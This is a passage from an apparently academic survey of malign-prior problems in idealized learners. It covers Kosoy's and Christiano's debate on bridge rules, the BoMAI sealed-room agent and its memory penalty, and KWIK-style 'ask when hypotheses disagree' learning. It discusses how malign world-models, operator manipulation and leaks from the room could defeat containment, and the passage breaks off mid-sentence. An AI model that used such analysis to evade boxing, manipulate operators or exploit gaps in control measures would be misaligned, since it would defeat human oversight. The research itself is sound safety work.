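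Kosoy answered that the bridge rule's complexity isn't free, and gave a rough count. To pick out the output of a program of length n, the bridge rule needs a particular automaton with a number of states at least proportional to n. Take it to be n, and suppose the randomly drawn automaton has m states, with m much larger than n. There are m!/(m−n)! ways to match the n required states with states of the large automaton, which is about m^n. Each required state has two transitions, one for each bit, and each transition leads to the right place with probability 1/m. All 2n are therefore right with probability m^(−2n). The chance of finding the required automaton inside the large one is then roughly

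m!/(m−n)! × m^(−2n) ≈ m^(−n).

This is far less than 2^(−n), the weight the same program would have if it were simply the physics. With n = 100 and m = 1,000,000, the hypothesis incurs a penalty of nearly 2,000 bits to avoid one of 100 bits.

The count deals with giant universes, but it also exposes a weakness in the proposal. It applies to every bridge rule, including honest ones. A rule's probability depends on how many table entries have to be right, not on how neatly the table can be described, so a rule that needs 200 particular states is much less likely than one that needs 100. If a small automaton can read the attackers' channel and only a large one can read a camera on Earth, the attackers keep an advantage, possibly a bigger one than before. Kosoy's agreement theorem would have to rule this out, but she has only suggested that such a theorem should exist.

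### Giving the true hypothesis a cheaper address

Another approach is to make the honest bridge rule shorter. In her comment under *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Kosoy suggests letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code with little added description length. The honest hypothesis could then locate the place where this code exists and read the observations there, without a long description of where the camera is in space and time. She adds that the designers might also supply models of physics, or even the agent's bridge rules, for hypotheses to refer to just as briefly.

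The ideal predictor can't do this because it has no finite source code. Kosoy explains to Filan that a hypothesis referring to an uncomputable agent's code is infinitely long. An agent with access to a sufficiently powerful computer might get around this by referring to a short version of itself that the computer can run. The suggestion also doesn't remove the attackers, since their simulations may run the agent's code, and a search for the code will find those copies too. The agent then faces Taylor's problem of counting copies again. But Kosoy hoped only to bring the true hypothesis's weight into the same range as the malign hypotheses' weights, and left the rest to a cautious learner. The search for one's own code later became part of her theory of physicalist beliefs.

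A more ambitious idea is to give an AI an "atheist prior", which excludes simulation hypotheses. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy proposes a field called metacosmology that could in principle make this possible. It would study which simple mathematical laws produce universes with intelligent life, and what the inhabitants of those universes tend to want. Designers could then use the resulting theory of who runs simulations and why to construct the prior.

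The theory would have to be very good. Programs aren't labeled as simulation hypotheses, so designers would need to recognize them by their behavior or structure, and any type of simulator they overlooked would keep its prior weight.

### Whether a remaining gap matters

Christiano describes Kosoy's approach as trying to write down the "right" universal prior, and says it scares him. He thinks the bridge rule is only one of several ways in which a prior written by people is predictably bad, along with the anthropic update and the choice of programming language. Agents inside a hypothesis also observe logical facts while they evolve, and the prior has not taken those facts into account. He fears that unless the designers get nearly everything right, attackers will have a gap to exploit. The designers need only keep the malign-to-true ratio manageable, but that may still take great precision.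 If models are a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if the intended one needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. That difference is one part in ten billion of the length, but it would give the treacherous model 2^100 times the prior weight of the intended one.

Kosoy replies that attackers can't exploit every gap. Suppose the prior is biased toward universes made of discrete grids, and gives each of them 2^50 times too much weight. Attackers in grid universes benefit, but because they evolved there, they will tend to share the bias and aim their attacks mostly at other grid universes. If they give ours 2^50 times too little attention, the two effects cancel. She therefore argues that most biases change the weights of the malign hypotheses and the true one in similar ways.

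This depends on the attackers having the same biases as the prior. Christiano doubts that the prior people write down will match anyone's real beliefs that closely. The attackers in his argument also study their targets' predictors, so they have every reason to correct for a bias they know about. Kosoy agrees that the match will be imperfect but thinks it can be good enough, much as any two reasonable universal machines give similar versions of Solomonoff's prior. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because those versions are similar only up to a constant factor, and the attackers' entire advantage may be a constant factor. Kosoy also thinks that infra-Bayesianism, her theory of learning under Knightian uncertainty, resolves much of the confusion about anthropic reasoning and logical uncertainty. But she has no full specification of the correct prior, and expects that finding one would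 be most of the way to building artificial general intelligence.

Christiano prefers to make the predictor reason as well as any attacker inside its hypotheses, a property he calls epistemic competitiveness. The designers then don't have to list every flaw in advance. If an agent inside a hypothesis simulates only certain decisions because it notices they are especially important, the predictor should notice their importance too and care more about its own decision when it faces one. He illustrates the problem with a terrible programming language that requires every character to appear ten times. Under a prior based on that language, the best explanation of some data may be a program that first sets up a better language and then picks a random program in it. Such a program has an advantage because the better language gives a better prior, and it would lose that advantage if the predictor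 used the better prior from the start.

He thinks that designers who can't achieve competitiveness will be in trouble for other reasons, so it makes sense to treat it as a first line of defense. But he gives no algorithm for it, and Kosoy said she didn't understand the proposal. She hopes for something similar, though. A malign hypothesis is an efficient program that somehow has information about the universe it is attacking, which suggests to her that an efficient learner could find the true hypothesis too. Christiano answered that the attacker may have the easier job, since it can reason about a short list of possibilities while the learner has to search a vast space. Kosoy replied that the learner only needs a guarantee that it won't miss the true hypothesis. This would follow if a learner that finds a hypothesis also finds whatever that hypothesis has found. She considers this principle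 plausible but doesn't know how to prove it.

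## Is an agent safe if it is sealed in a room and cares about one episode only?

Designers could build an agent that has nothing to gain from power over the outside world, instead of searching for the correct prior. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such an agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) because it works in a sealed room and is indifferent to everything after the current episode. BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, which means it chooses actions to get as much reward as possible. Like the Solomonoff predictor, it is an ideal that no computer could run.

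An ordinary reinforcement learner of unlimited ability would be dangerous even if all its beliefs were true. Its surest way to get high reward is to take control of whatever supplies the reward and stop people from interfering. Sealing the agent in a room and making it care about only one episode removes this motive, provided the agent understands its situation. But it has to learn about its situation from data, and a wrong hypothesis could bring the motive back.

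### The room, the operator and the mentor

BoMAI's computer sits in the wall of a room with one door, and a human operator works inside. Each episode has m steps. At each step, the agent displays text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

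The agent's actions can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the rewards for that episode are fixed. Since the agent maximizes only those rewards, it would gain nothing by taking over the world. The operator is there to grade work that no program can grade, such as a research proposal, not to act as a safeguard.

BoMAI's hypotheses are world-models. A world-model ν takes the history and the agent's next action, and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. The agent updates the weights w(ν) by Bayes' rule, as the Solomonoff predictor does, but it doesn't take a weighted vote. At the start of each episode, with history h, it picks the one world-model with the most weight and plans the whole episode with it:

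ν̂ = the world-model ν that maximizes w(ν | h)

π* = the policy π that maximizes E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m | h], where π chooses the actions and ν̂ gives the probabilities of observations and rewards.

Here r_j is the reward at step j, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

An agent that always followed π* might never discover a better course, so it also has to explore. Michael Cohen explains the danger of this under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the 2019 forum post that presented a first version of the design. A sufficiently curious agent would have to try killing everyone, just to check whether this raised its reward. BoMAI therefore leaves exploration to a second person, the mentor, who chooses every action in some episodes. The agent keeps weights over possible mentor policies as well as over world-models, and it hands an episode to the mentor with probability

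p = min{1, η × IG}.

η is a positive constant, and IG is the information that the agent expects to gain by watching the mentor for one episode:

IG = E[Σ w′(ν, π) ln(w′(ν, π) / w(ν, π))], summed over all pairs of a world-model ν and a mentor policy π.

A pair's current weight is w, and its weight after the episode would be w′. Suppose only two pairs remain, each with weight 0.5, and one episode with the mentor would settle which is right. IG is then ln 2, or about 0.69, and with η = 0.5 the mentor takes over with probability 0.35. If one pair has weight 0.99 instead, IG is 0.056 and the probability falls to about 0.03.

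### What the agent provably learns

The results about the agent's ability assume what Cohen and colleagues call Prior Support, which requires that the "true environment μ is in the class of world-models M" and that the "true human-mentor-policy π^h is in the class of policies P." This is realizability, applied to both the world and the mentor. It requires the classes to be huge, for example all computable functions. The priors must also have finite entropy, so the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty.

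The first theorem limits exploration. If p_i is the probability that the mentor takes over episode i, then

E[Σ p_i²] ≤ η Ent(w) / (w(π^h) w(μ)) < ∞, summed over all episodes i.

Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, and the denominator contains the prior weights of the mentor's real policy and the true environment. In the proof, the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and each episode reduces it by at least p × IG on average. Since p is at most η × IG, that reduction is at least p²/η, so the sum of p² over all episodes is finite.

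The probability of calling the mentor therefore tends to 0, although the number of calls may still be infinite. If p_i were 1/i, the mentor would handle about 14 of the first million episodes and would never stop being needed. The bound is very loose. If the true environment has a prior weight of 2^(−500), the bound is at least 2^500 times η Ent(w), which is too large to be informative over any realistic stretch of time.

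Two further theorems concern prediction. With probability 1, the leading world-model's forecasts approach the true probabilities for episodes in which the mentor acts, and for episodes in which the agent follows its own plan. It follows that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, to within any fixed margin:

lim inf (V^B − V^h) ≥ 0 with probability 1, as the number of episodes grows.

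V^B and V^h are the expected rewards of the agent and the mentor in an episode. Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence. They expect, but don't prove, that BoMAI will do far better than its mentor, because no human learns everything that can be learned from observations. The theorems also guarantee nothing about actions that neither the agent nor the mentor takes, so the leading world-model can be wrong about those forever.

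### Why the room is not enough

Power over the outside world is useless to BoMAI, but its world-model has to reflect this. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't. The reward that the operator enters ends up as a number in the computer's memory. One world-model predicts the reward the operator enters, and another predicts the number in memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the past data equally well.

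Under the second model, however, the agent could earn maximum reward by tricking the operator into starting a process, after the operator leaves the room, that changes the stored number. An agent that planned with this model would therefore want to influence the outside world. The model contains no scheming agents, but it attaches reward to the wrong event, and BoMAI would plan to maximize that reward. The data can't distinguish the two models, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

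### The memory penalty

Nothing outside can affect the room while the door is shut, so a program that simulates the true environment can put off simulating the outside world until the episode ends. A program that ties reward to outside consequences can't do this, because it has to compute those consequences before it outputs the reward. The prior can therefore favor programs that delay the outside simulation.

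Each world-model is a Turing machine, a simple formal computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and it writes observations and rewards on a third. For its own calculations it has a tape with ℓ cells and a tape of unlimited length. During an episode it can't move along the unlimited tape, so it has only ℓ cells to work with. Between episodes it can use both tapes but can't write any output. The prior weight of machine number k with ℓ cells is

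w(ν_k, ℓ) ∝ β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1,

multiplied by a factor for k that the 2019 paper leaves open. The speed prior charges for time in a similar way.

Suppose the true world-model needs 1,000 cells, a rival that tracks outside consequences needs 1,200, and the factor for k favors the rival by 2^100. With β = 0.9, the 200 extra cells reduce the rival's weight by a factor of about 2^30, so the rival still leads. With β = 0.5, they reduce it by 2^200, and the true model leads by 2^100. The penalty therefore works if β is small enough, but designers would need to know the size of the rival's advantage to choose β.

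### The safety theorem

The paper calls a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in the same episode. The operator's entries are such a feature, unlike the later content of a memory cell.

The theorem's second assumption, Space Requirements, is that for sufficiently small ε, with probability 1 and for every episode i, any world-model that is "non-benign and ε-accurate-on-policy-after-i" also "uses more space than μ." A model is ε-accurate if, given how the agent actually acts, its probability for any event after episode i is within ε of the true one. The intuition is that modeling the room and the outside world takes more memory than modeling the room alone. Cohen and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm.

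Under these assumptions they prove that

lim P[there is an episode i₀ after which ν̂ is always benign] = 1, as β → 0.

The proof first combines all the world-models that need more memory than μ into a single rival. An earlier result of Hutter's shows that the probability of this rival out-predicting μ by a factor of c infinitely often is at most 1/c. If β is so small that μ starts with more than 1,000 times the rival's weight, the chance that these models lead infinitely often is at most 0.1%. Another part of Hutter's work shows that the leading model eventually becomes ε-accurate. By the Space Requirements assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than μ, so once such models no longer lead, the accurate model that leads must be benign.

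The argument depends mostly on this assumption, and Cohen and colleagues offer a small test of it. They used the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard tasks for reinforcement learners, as of September 3, 2019. For each of ten tasks, they found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. They used the width of its widest layer as a measure of memory, and the number of variables in the task's state as a measure of the environment's size. The widths were between 8 and 24 units on the three tasks with two to four variables, between 64 and 128 on the five tasks with six to eleven variables, and 400 and 1,600 on the two tasks with 24 variables.

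Networks were larger for larger environments, but this is weak evidence. The last two tasks have the same number of variables but differ fourfold in width. The leaderboard didn't reward small networks, and a network that chooses actions isn't a model of its environment. Cohen and colleagues claim only that the assumption can be tested. They think a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

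Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, keep the theorems and the Gym data but write out the prior in full:

w(ν_k, ℓ) ∝ β^(ℓ + log₂ S) / (S² N_S).

S is the number of internal states of machine k, and N_S is the number of machines with S states. A machine can store information in its internal states as well as on its tape, and doubling the number of states adds as much storage as one extra cell. The 2019 version counted only the cells, so a machine could in principle have represented part of the outside world in its states without that storage being counted. Writing out the prior also makes it possible to prove that its entropy is finite, which the earlier paper required without proof.

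### What "asymptotically" leaves open

The theorem gives no bound on i₀, the episode after which the world-model stays benign. Wei Dai asked for one in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, because a single bad episode might be a disaster. Cohen could only refer him to an appendix on a question that Cohen hadn't yet thought through carefully.

The papers argue informally that the agent is safe in the early episodes. It will soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor can teach it this through repetition. It should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for an agent that builds up its knowledge gradually, but less reassuring for a malign hypothesis, whose agents may have worked out what is outside the room before the first episode.

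The theorem also does not exclude such a hypothesis in advance. Accuracy in the paper's sense covers the whole future, so a hypothesis that will err badly was never accurate, but the agent may learn this only when the error happens. Christiano pointed out that the theorem allows aliens in a hypothesis to cause trouble any finite number of times before the hypothesis loses enough weight to stop them. The proof assumes that the agent and its users survive until then.

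Christiano went further, arguing that such a result doesn't need the special prior. A wrong world-model does harm by making the agent act on a false expectation, and the outcome counts against the model. This can happen only finitely often under any prior that gives the true model some weight. Cohen replied that this kind of proof relies on the agent trying unsafe actions and learning from the results, while his own shows that predictions about untried actions are safe without the agent having to try them. Christiano doubted that it did, because many other things resemble the memory cell.

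Cohen also considered having the mentor run the first E episodes. If E is large enough, the first episode that the agent controls is benign, but the world-model may not be benign in some later period. He argued that the agent could then be dangerous only through confusion, as a self-driving car can be. He couldn't think of a plausible and dangerous world-model for that period, but he considered this weak evidence because he had taken months to notice the problem with the memory cell.

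The penalty also involves a trade-off. If β is very small, the agent ignores every world-model that needs much memory until it has seen a vast amount of data. Wei Dai raised the same problem for the first version of the design, which penalized computing time. The leading model just copies out random bits if the penalty is extreme, and may be malign if it is mild. There might be no setting that is both safe and useful, and trial and error is a dangerous way to look for one. Cohen suggested starting with a severe limit and relaxing it step by step. Wei Dai answered that the designers wouldn't know when they had gone too far.

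### Malign world-models that economize

Most of the forum discussion concerned that first version, which penalized computing time in each episode. Christiano pointed out that the prior did not penalize the time needed to construct a world-model's program, so the program could include a table of precomputed predictions for the first N episodes. The penalty would then have no effect until N was unimaginably large. Christiano thought agents inside a hypothesis would probably take over before that. Cohen put the chance at about one in five, agreed this was far too high, and changed the prior.

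Wei Dai described a malign hypothesis that would run faster than the true one. Exact quantum physics is so slow to simulate that the leading world-model would be an approximation for a long time. That approximation might be a program containing an alien superintelligence, which invents shortcuts for predicting the operator and later makes BoMAI print something that takes over the operator's mind. Cohen replied that a program that simulates aliens using a shortcut must be slower than one that uses the shortcut directly.

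Wei Dai answered that the program containing the agent may be shorter than the shortcut, which could make up for the lost speed. A good shortcut takes many bits to write down, while an agent with a reason to invent it may take few. He compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence rather than a list of solutions to every problem it will meet. Christiano added that the aliens might lose no speed at all if their simulated physics had a bug that let them run code directly on the underlying machine. The discussion ended with Cohen's reply that such features have to be built in and make the program longer. With enough of them, the program becomes the shortcut plus an instruction to betray the user, which is longer than the shortcut alone.

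Cohen also argued from the fact that BoMAI uses only the world-model with the most weight. If malign programs outweigh the true one only in total, they can win a weighted vote, but BoMAI would still follow the true one. The total malign weight relative to the true model's then matters less than the weight of the strongest malign hypothesis. But if that hypothesis alone outweighs the true one, BoMAI follows it completely. Christiano expected something like this, since his argument suggests that the simplest model is malign under most possible laws of physics.

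Rohin Shah proposed a world-model that skips some calculations to save computation. It predicts accurately for every action that the mentor might take. For other actions it immediately outputs a reward of 0, except for the one it is steering BoMAI toward, where it outputs the true reward. BoMAI then chooses that action, as long as its reward is at least as high as that of the mentor's best action. The false zeros are never detected, because nobody takes those actions. Cohen answered that if the model selects actions for their effects outside the room, it has to compute those effects, so the penalty applies, and if it doesn't, its choices are harmless.

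The later switch from penalizing time to penalizing memory helps against Shah's model in one way. A program can reuse memory, so skipping a calculation saves memory only if that calculation needed more than any other. But the new penalty covers only the memory used during an episode. Agents inside a hypothesis could plan between episodes, on the unlimited tape, and carry a short list of favored actions into the next one, which would take few memory cells. If the honest predictions it replaces need many, the malign model might use less memory than the true one, and the Space Requirements assumption would fail. The 2019 exchange predates the memory penalty, so it doesn't address this case.

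Joe Collman and David Krueger questioned the intuition that simulating the outside world is unnecessary. An operator deciding on a reward may be thinking about what will happen after leaving the room, so a world-model that simulates those events may predict the operator better. If the true model already simulates them, a dangerous one would need little additional simulation. Cohen replied that it is enough if some of the additional simulation is useless. He wanted to derive this from a more basic principle about simulating alternatives, but he couldn't find a way to formalize one.

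### Leaks from the room

The argument for BoMAI's safety also depends on the room actually being sealed. Otherwise, the agent might affect the outside world during an episode, and the effects might reach its reward before the episode ends. In that case, the agent would have a motive to seek power even with the true world-model, and better learning would make it more dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues sketch a suitable room that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, including the operator. The design rests on three assumptions:

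1. Information can cross space only through matter waves (such as sound), packets of matter, light and gravitational waves.
2. The operator cannot "initiate a nuclear reaction using only his body and clothes."
3. The operator cannot "control his emission of any massive particles that pass through glass."

They even consider whether someone outside could locate the operator from the neutrinos the operator's body blocks, about one every few years.

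One critic in the forum discussion still wouldn't trust the room with a superintelligence, which may understand physics better than its builders do. Cohen thought it very unlikely that an isolated person or computer could use an undiscovered channel, and said that people should shut BoMAI down if they ever discovered such a channel. Another commenter thought the room added little safety. They argued that BoMAI is safe because manipulating the operator is the easiest way to get reward, so it never needs to try anything harder. Making the operator harder to manipulate would then make escape more attractive. Cohen disagreed, holding that the agent lacks outside goals if and only if the room is secure, however hard the operator is to manipulate.

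### Harm through the operator

The operator eventually leaves the room after reading everything BoMAI printed. BoMAI is rewarded for being convincing, and for being correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. BoMAI would say no even if the right answer were yes, because if it said yes, the operator would leave to get treatment and the reward would stop.

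Wei Dai thought it more than 90% likely that, if conversations are long enough, BoMAI's best policy is something like hypnosis. BoMAI might persuade the operator to adopt a world view that calls for generous rewards, or give answers that feel deeply insightful. The operator might then spread these ideas outside, and persuasive bad ideas could permanently damage humanity's prospects even if BoMAI never aimed to do so. Cohen replied that an extreme outcome is unlikely when nothing is optimizing for it. If operators came out manipulated, the designers could change the setup, for instance by adding a second person who watches the operator and can end the episode. Wei Dai objected that if the designers keep patching one form of manipulation after another, they are more likely to eventually encounter a catastrophic one.

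Cohen's reply is reasonable for an agent with a benign world-model. Until the world-model becomes benign, the leading hypothesis may be malign, and the agents in that hypothesis do care what happens outside the room. They could choose the printed text for its effect on the operator's later behavior, and the sealed door wouldn't stop them. Cohen also conceded that nothing in the design keeps BoMAI from running simulations that contain suffering.

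### What the agent would be good for

Christiano doubted BoMAI would be worth the resources it needs. If its designers had a world-model good enough to simulate people, they could simulate a person thinking for a long time, which seemed to him safer and more useful. BoMAI's planner also examines a number of action sequences that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Given that many model evaluations, Christiano would bet on an equally large number of simulated humans, who could run the same search or find something smarter to do. Cohen answered that a practical version would replace the exhaustive search with a faster one, though designers would have to check that this didn't introduce new hidden agents.

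Christiano's main complaint was that users would get answers that look good to a human, and that these users would soon fall behind competitors with less restricted AI advisers. In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues respond with two variants. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. They hope that an intelligent opponent will expose convincing but false arguments.

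The other variant receives no reward from the operator. At the end of each episode, the operator states a probability that some described event will happen, and the agent tries to print texts that make this forecast accurate. A forecast of probability q scores ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The agent learns how events turn out from a log, which it models as independent of its own actions, so it sees no way to rig the results. The agent would still need to be sealed in the room, because otherwise it would have a motive to seize power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

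## How does a learner that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree stay safe?

BoMAI acts on one world-model at a time. A learner could instead compare the predictions of all its credible hypotheses before each step and ask a person for help when they differ. It could do this without identifying which hypothesis is malign.

### Learning that allows "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, gave this kind of learning its standard definition. They wanted reinforcement learners to tell which parts of their environment they had already learned, and were not concerned with malign hypotheses. One of their examples shows why fitting the observed data isn't enough. An agent travels repeatedly between two points and learns what each stretch of road costs. After taking a route that costs 13, it finds a formula that fits the costs it has seen perfectly but predicts 14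 for another route, which really costs 12. The agent therefore never tries the cheaper route or discovers the error. A more careful learner would work out which costs follow from its data and treat the others as unknown.

In "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, each hypothesis is a function from inputs to outputs. An opponent secretly picks the true hypothesis h* from the learner's class H. Then, at every step:

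1. The opponent picks an input x and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner outputs either a prediction ŷ or "I don't know".
3. If it predicts, ŷ must be within a margin τ of h*(x). A single larger error makes the whole run a failure.
4. If it outputs "I don't know", it observes the correct output, possibly with noise.

The probability of a failed run must be at most φ. The learner can output "I don't know" at most B(τ, φ) times, and each such output is a query. Ideally, this bound grows only polynomially as τ and φ shrink and the class gets larger.

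The KWIK definition permits no serious errors and limits the number of queries, whereas Solomonoff's bound limits total error. It also lets an opponent choose the inputs, so the guarantee holds even if the inputs at the decisive moment are nothing like the earlier data.

### The unanimity rule

The simplest KWIK algorithm for a finite hypothesis class without noise keeps a list of the hypotheses that no answer has contradicted. If all the hypotheses on the list make the same prediction, the learner outputs that prediction. Otherwise it makes a query and deletes every hypothesis that predicted wrongly. Each query deletes at least one hypothesis, and the true one always stays, so the learner makes at most |H| − 1 queries, where |H| is the number of hypotheses.

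Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is present and another, the peacemaker, is not. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With 10 patrons there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs, so the owner needs at most 89 queries. Memorizing the outcome for every possible group of patrons could take 1,024 queries.

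The table shows the rule applied to four hypotheses about whether a person would choose action 0 or action 1. T is the true hypothesis and M is malign, while A and B are simply mistaken.

| Step | T | M | A | B | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Outputs 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Asks, hears 1, deletes A |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | Outputs 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | Asks, hears 0, deletes B |
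| 5 | 0 | 1 | – | – | Asks, hears 0, deletes M |
| 6 | 1 | – | – | – | Outputs 1 |

M first errs at step 5, and the only effect is a query. The result would be the same if M had 2^100 times the weight of T, because the learner doesn't use the weights. As long as T is on the list, the learner outputs only predictions that T also makes, so no malign hypothesis can make it output a false one. If several malign hypotheses err at the same step, T's prediction still differs from theirs, and one query deletes them all.

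In the sealed-room example, a learner using the unanimity rule would output "I don't know" at the decisive bit. Its users wouldn't build the machine, but they would have to wait a year for the human's answer, which is the delay they wanted to avoid.

### What the rule costs

A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can save many queries by guessing. Suppose an object belongs to a category exactly when it has all of certain features, and the learner must find out which of n features matter. Li and colleagues note that a learner can guess "no" whenever it is unsure and make at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need a number of queries proportional to 2^(n/2). With 40 features, the guessing learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may need something like a million queries.

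*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners that may make some mistakes and sometimes answer "I don't know". KWIK learning, which allows no mistakes, is at one extreme, and learning without queries is at the other. A compromise makes sense when all mistakes are about equally harmful, but it offers little protection against a malign hypothesis, which needs to cause only one mistake and can choose which one.

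The guarantee also depends on realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is in the learner's class. Li and colleagues want the limit on queries to hold even if the true hypothesis is missing, although the predictions may then be wrong. The learner would therefore still stop asking eventually. If the remaining hypotheses were all malign and all erred in the same way, it would output their prediction without a query. Li and colleagues leave learning without realizability as an open problem.

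### From ambiguous pictures to malign priors

Christiano described a closely related problem in *Active learning for opaque predictors*. He imagined a predictor that gives 50% probability to an adversarial simulation hypothesis and 50% to the intended model of its surroundings. The two might disagree on only a few strategically chosen questions, but a human answer to any of them would eliminate the simulation hypothesis. People have time to check only a small share of the predictor's answers, so they need to find such a question quickly. Christiano suggested searching for questions on which the predictors disagree and asking a human to answer them.

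Jessica Taylor's *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* considers n predictors, of which one is good and the others may be "arbitrarily evil". If the learner searches for questions on which the predictors disagree, an evil predictor could disagree on purpose about some bizarre question that does harm when a human reads it, and the search would then select that question. Taylor's learner instead takes questions in the order they come up. If the predictors with good records agree, it outputs their answer. Otherwise it asks the human, outputs the human's answer, and scores every predictor on it. An evil predictor can still wait for a particular question, but it can't invent one, and a question that comes up naturally is unlikely to be harmful, provided the rest of the system is sound.

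Taylor noted that this approach resembles KWIK learning, but that the predictors might disagree when the system can't safely stop to ask. As a partial solution, she proposed predicting which questions will come up and asking the contested ones early. The search for these questions must be weak and must not look inside the predictors, or an evil predictor could again arrange for the human to see a question of its choice.

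Taylor worked on this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as part of a more general problem called inductive ambiguity identification, or noticing when the training data fit more than one idea of what the user wants. The general problem does not involve scheming agents. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an old story about an army's neural network that was trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognize brightness. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank types and another about brightness would ask for help when it first saw an American tank in sunshine.

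Asking for help when hypotheses disagree works only if the correct hypothesis is among them. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a learner that considers only brightness. It might show the user random patterns of medium brightness and ask whether they are tanks. The user would say no, and the learner would conclude that tanks are very bright. It would have asked many questions about the brightness cutoff but never whether brightness is what distinguishes tanks.

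Kosoy made the connection to malign priors in her comment under *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. She suggested an agent that could act safely while true and malign hypotheses both have appreciable weight. It would infer a teacher's goals from the teacher's behavior but give little weight to times when its hypotheses disagree. They can't disagree all the time, because the malign hypothesis loses weight each time the agent observes the teacher during a disagreement. The agent would learn the teacher's shorter-term goals for the period on which the hypotheses agree. Taylor replied that this sounded a lot like KWIK learning, and Kosoy agreed that the two are related, since both act conservatively when uncertain.

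Taylor's own attempts to extend KWIK learning were less successful. Her wiki page *Reliable prediction* (jessicat, 2016) says that it is hard to prove KWIK-learnability for classes more complicated than a small set of experts or a family of linear predictors. In a talk published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), she named realizability as one of the main problems. An earlier "agnostic" version of KWIK learning partly relaxes this assumption, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses.

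Taylor tried a weaker assumption, that the learner's prior Q contains a "grain of truth":

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every possible labeling f.

The learner may underrate any possibility relative to P, a better prior that it doesn't know, but never by more than a constant factor k. It could then consider a malign hypothesis more probable than the truth, but only by a limited factor.

Early results were encouraging. *Online learning 3: Adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* assumes that at least one option is entirely safe and that the learner is given overestimates of how often it should check for catastrophes, whose total is too high by at most a constant factor. Under these assumptions, the learner's total shortfall and its number of exploratory steps both grow more slowly than the number of decisions. By June 2017, however, Taylor had written in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS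 agenda* that this line of work looked like a dead end, though she wasn't highly confident.

### Christiano's hard case

The unanimity rule may need almost as many queries as there are hypotheses. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gave a case where this seems unavoidable, even if the human always gives the same answer to the same question.

The learner has N hypotheses about the human, one true and the rest bad. It faces N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. At one decision, which the learner can't identify in advance, all the bad hypotheses make the same catastrophic prediction. At each of the other decisions, a different bad hypothesis predicts that the correct action would be a disaster, and the other bad hypotheses predict correctly.

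In an example with N = 4, the learner has the true hypothesis and three bad ones, A, B and C. A alone disagrees with the others at the first decision, B at the second and C at the third. At the fourth, A, B and C agree on an action that would cause a catastrophe, and only the true hypothesis disagrees. All four decisions look alike, with the hypotheses split three to one. If the learner follows the majority without asking, it is right three times and then causes the catastrophe. If it asks whenever the hypotheses disagree, it eliminates A, B and C in turn, and only the true hypothesis is left for the fourth decision.

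Christiano concluded that the learner has to ask at all N decisions. Michael Cohen replied that the decisions are not quite symmetrical, since earlier queries eliminate some of the bad hypotheses, but he accepted the conclusion. In the example with four hypotheses, the exact number of queries is N − 1, which is also the limit for the unanimity rule.

If all N hypotheses have the same weight, the true one has weight 1/N, so the number of queries is roughly the inverse of the true hypothesis's prior weight. Christiano thought that this weight is probably below 2^(−10^14) for a model of a human. Bounds on prediction error, such as Solomonoff's, usually grow only with the logarithm of the inverse weight, but he saw no way to achieve that here. He thought a useful result would have to exploit how peculiar treacherous hypotheses are, since this means there may not be many of them.

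### Kosoy's algorithm

Kosoy replied with an algorithm that does this. Most false hypotheses are not malign, so the learner can safely outvote them. It needs to be careful only when the malign hypotheses could have changed the outcome of the vote.

The algorithm uses two known numbers. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and all the malign hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most ε. At the start, the learner discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. At each step it adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict 0, which gives p₀, and of those that predict 1, which gives p₁. Then:

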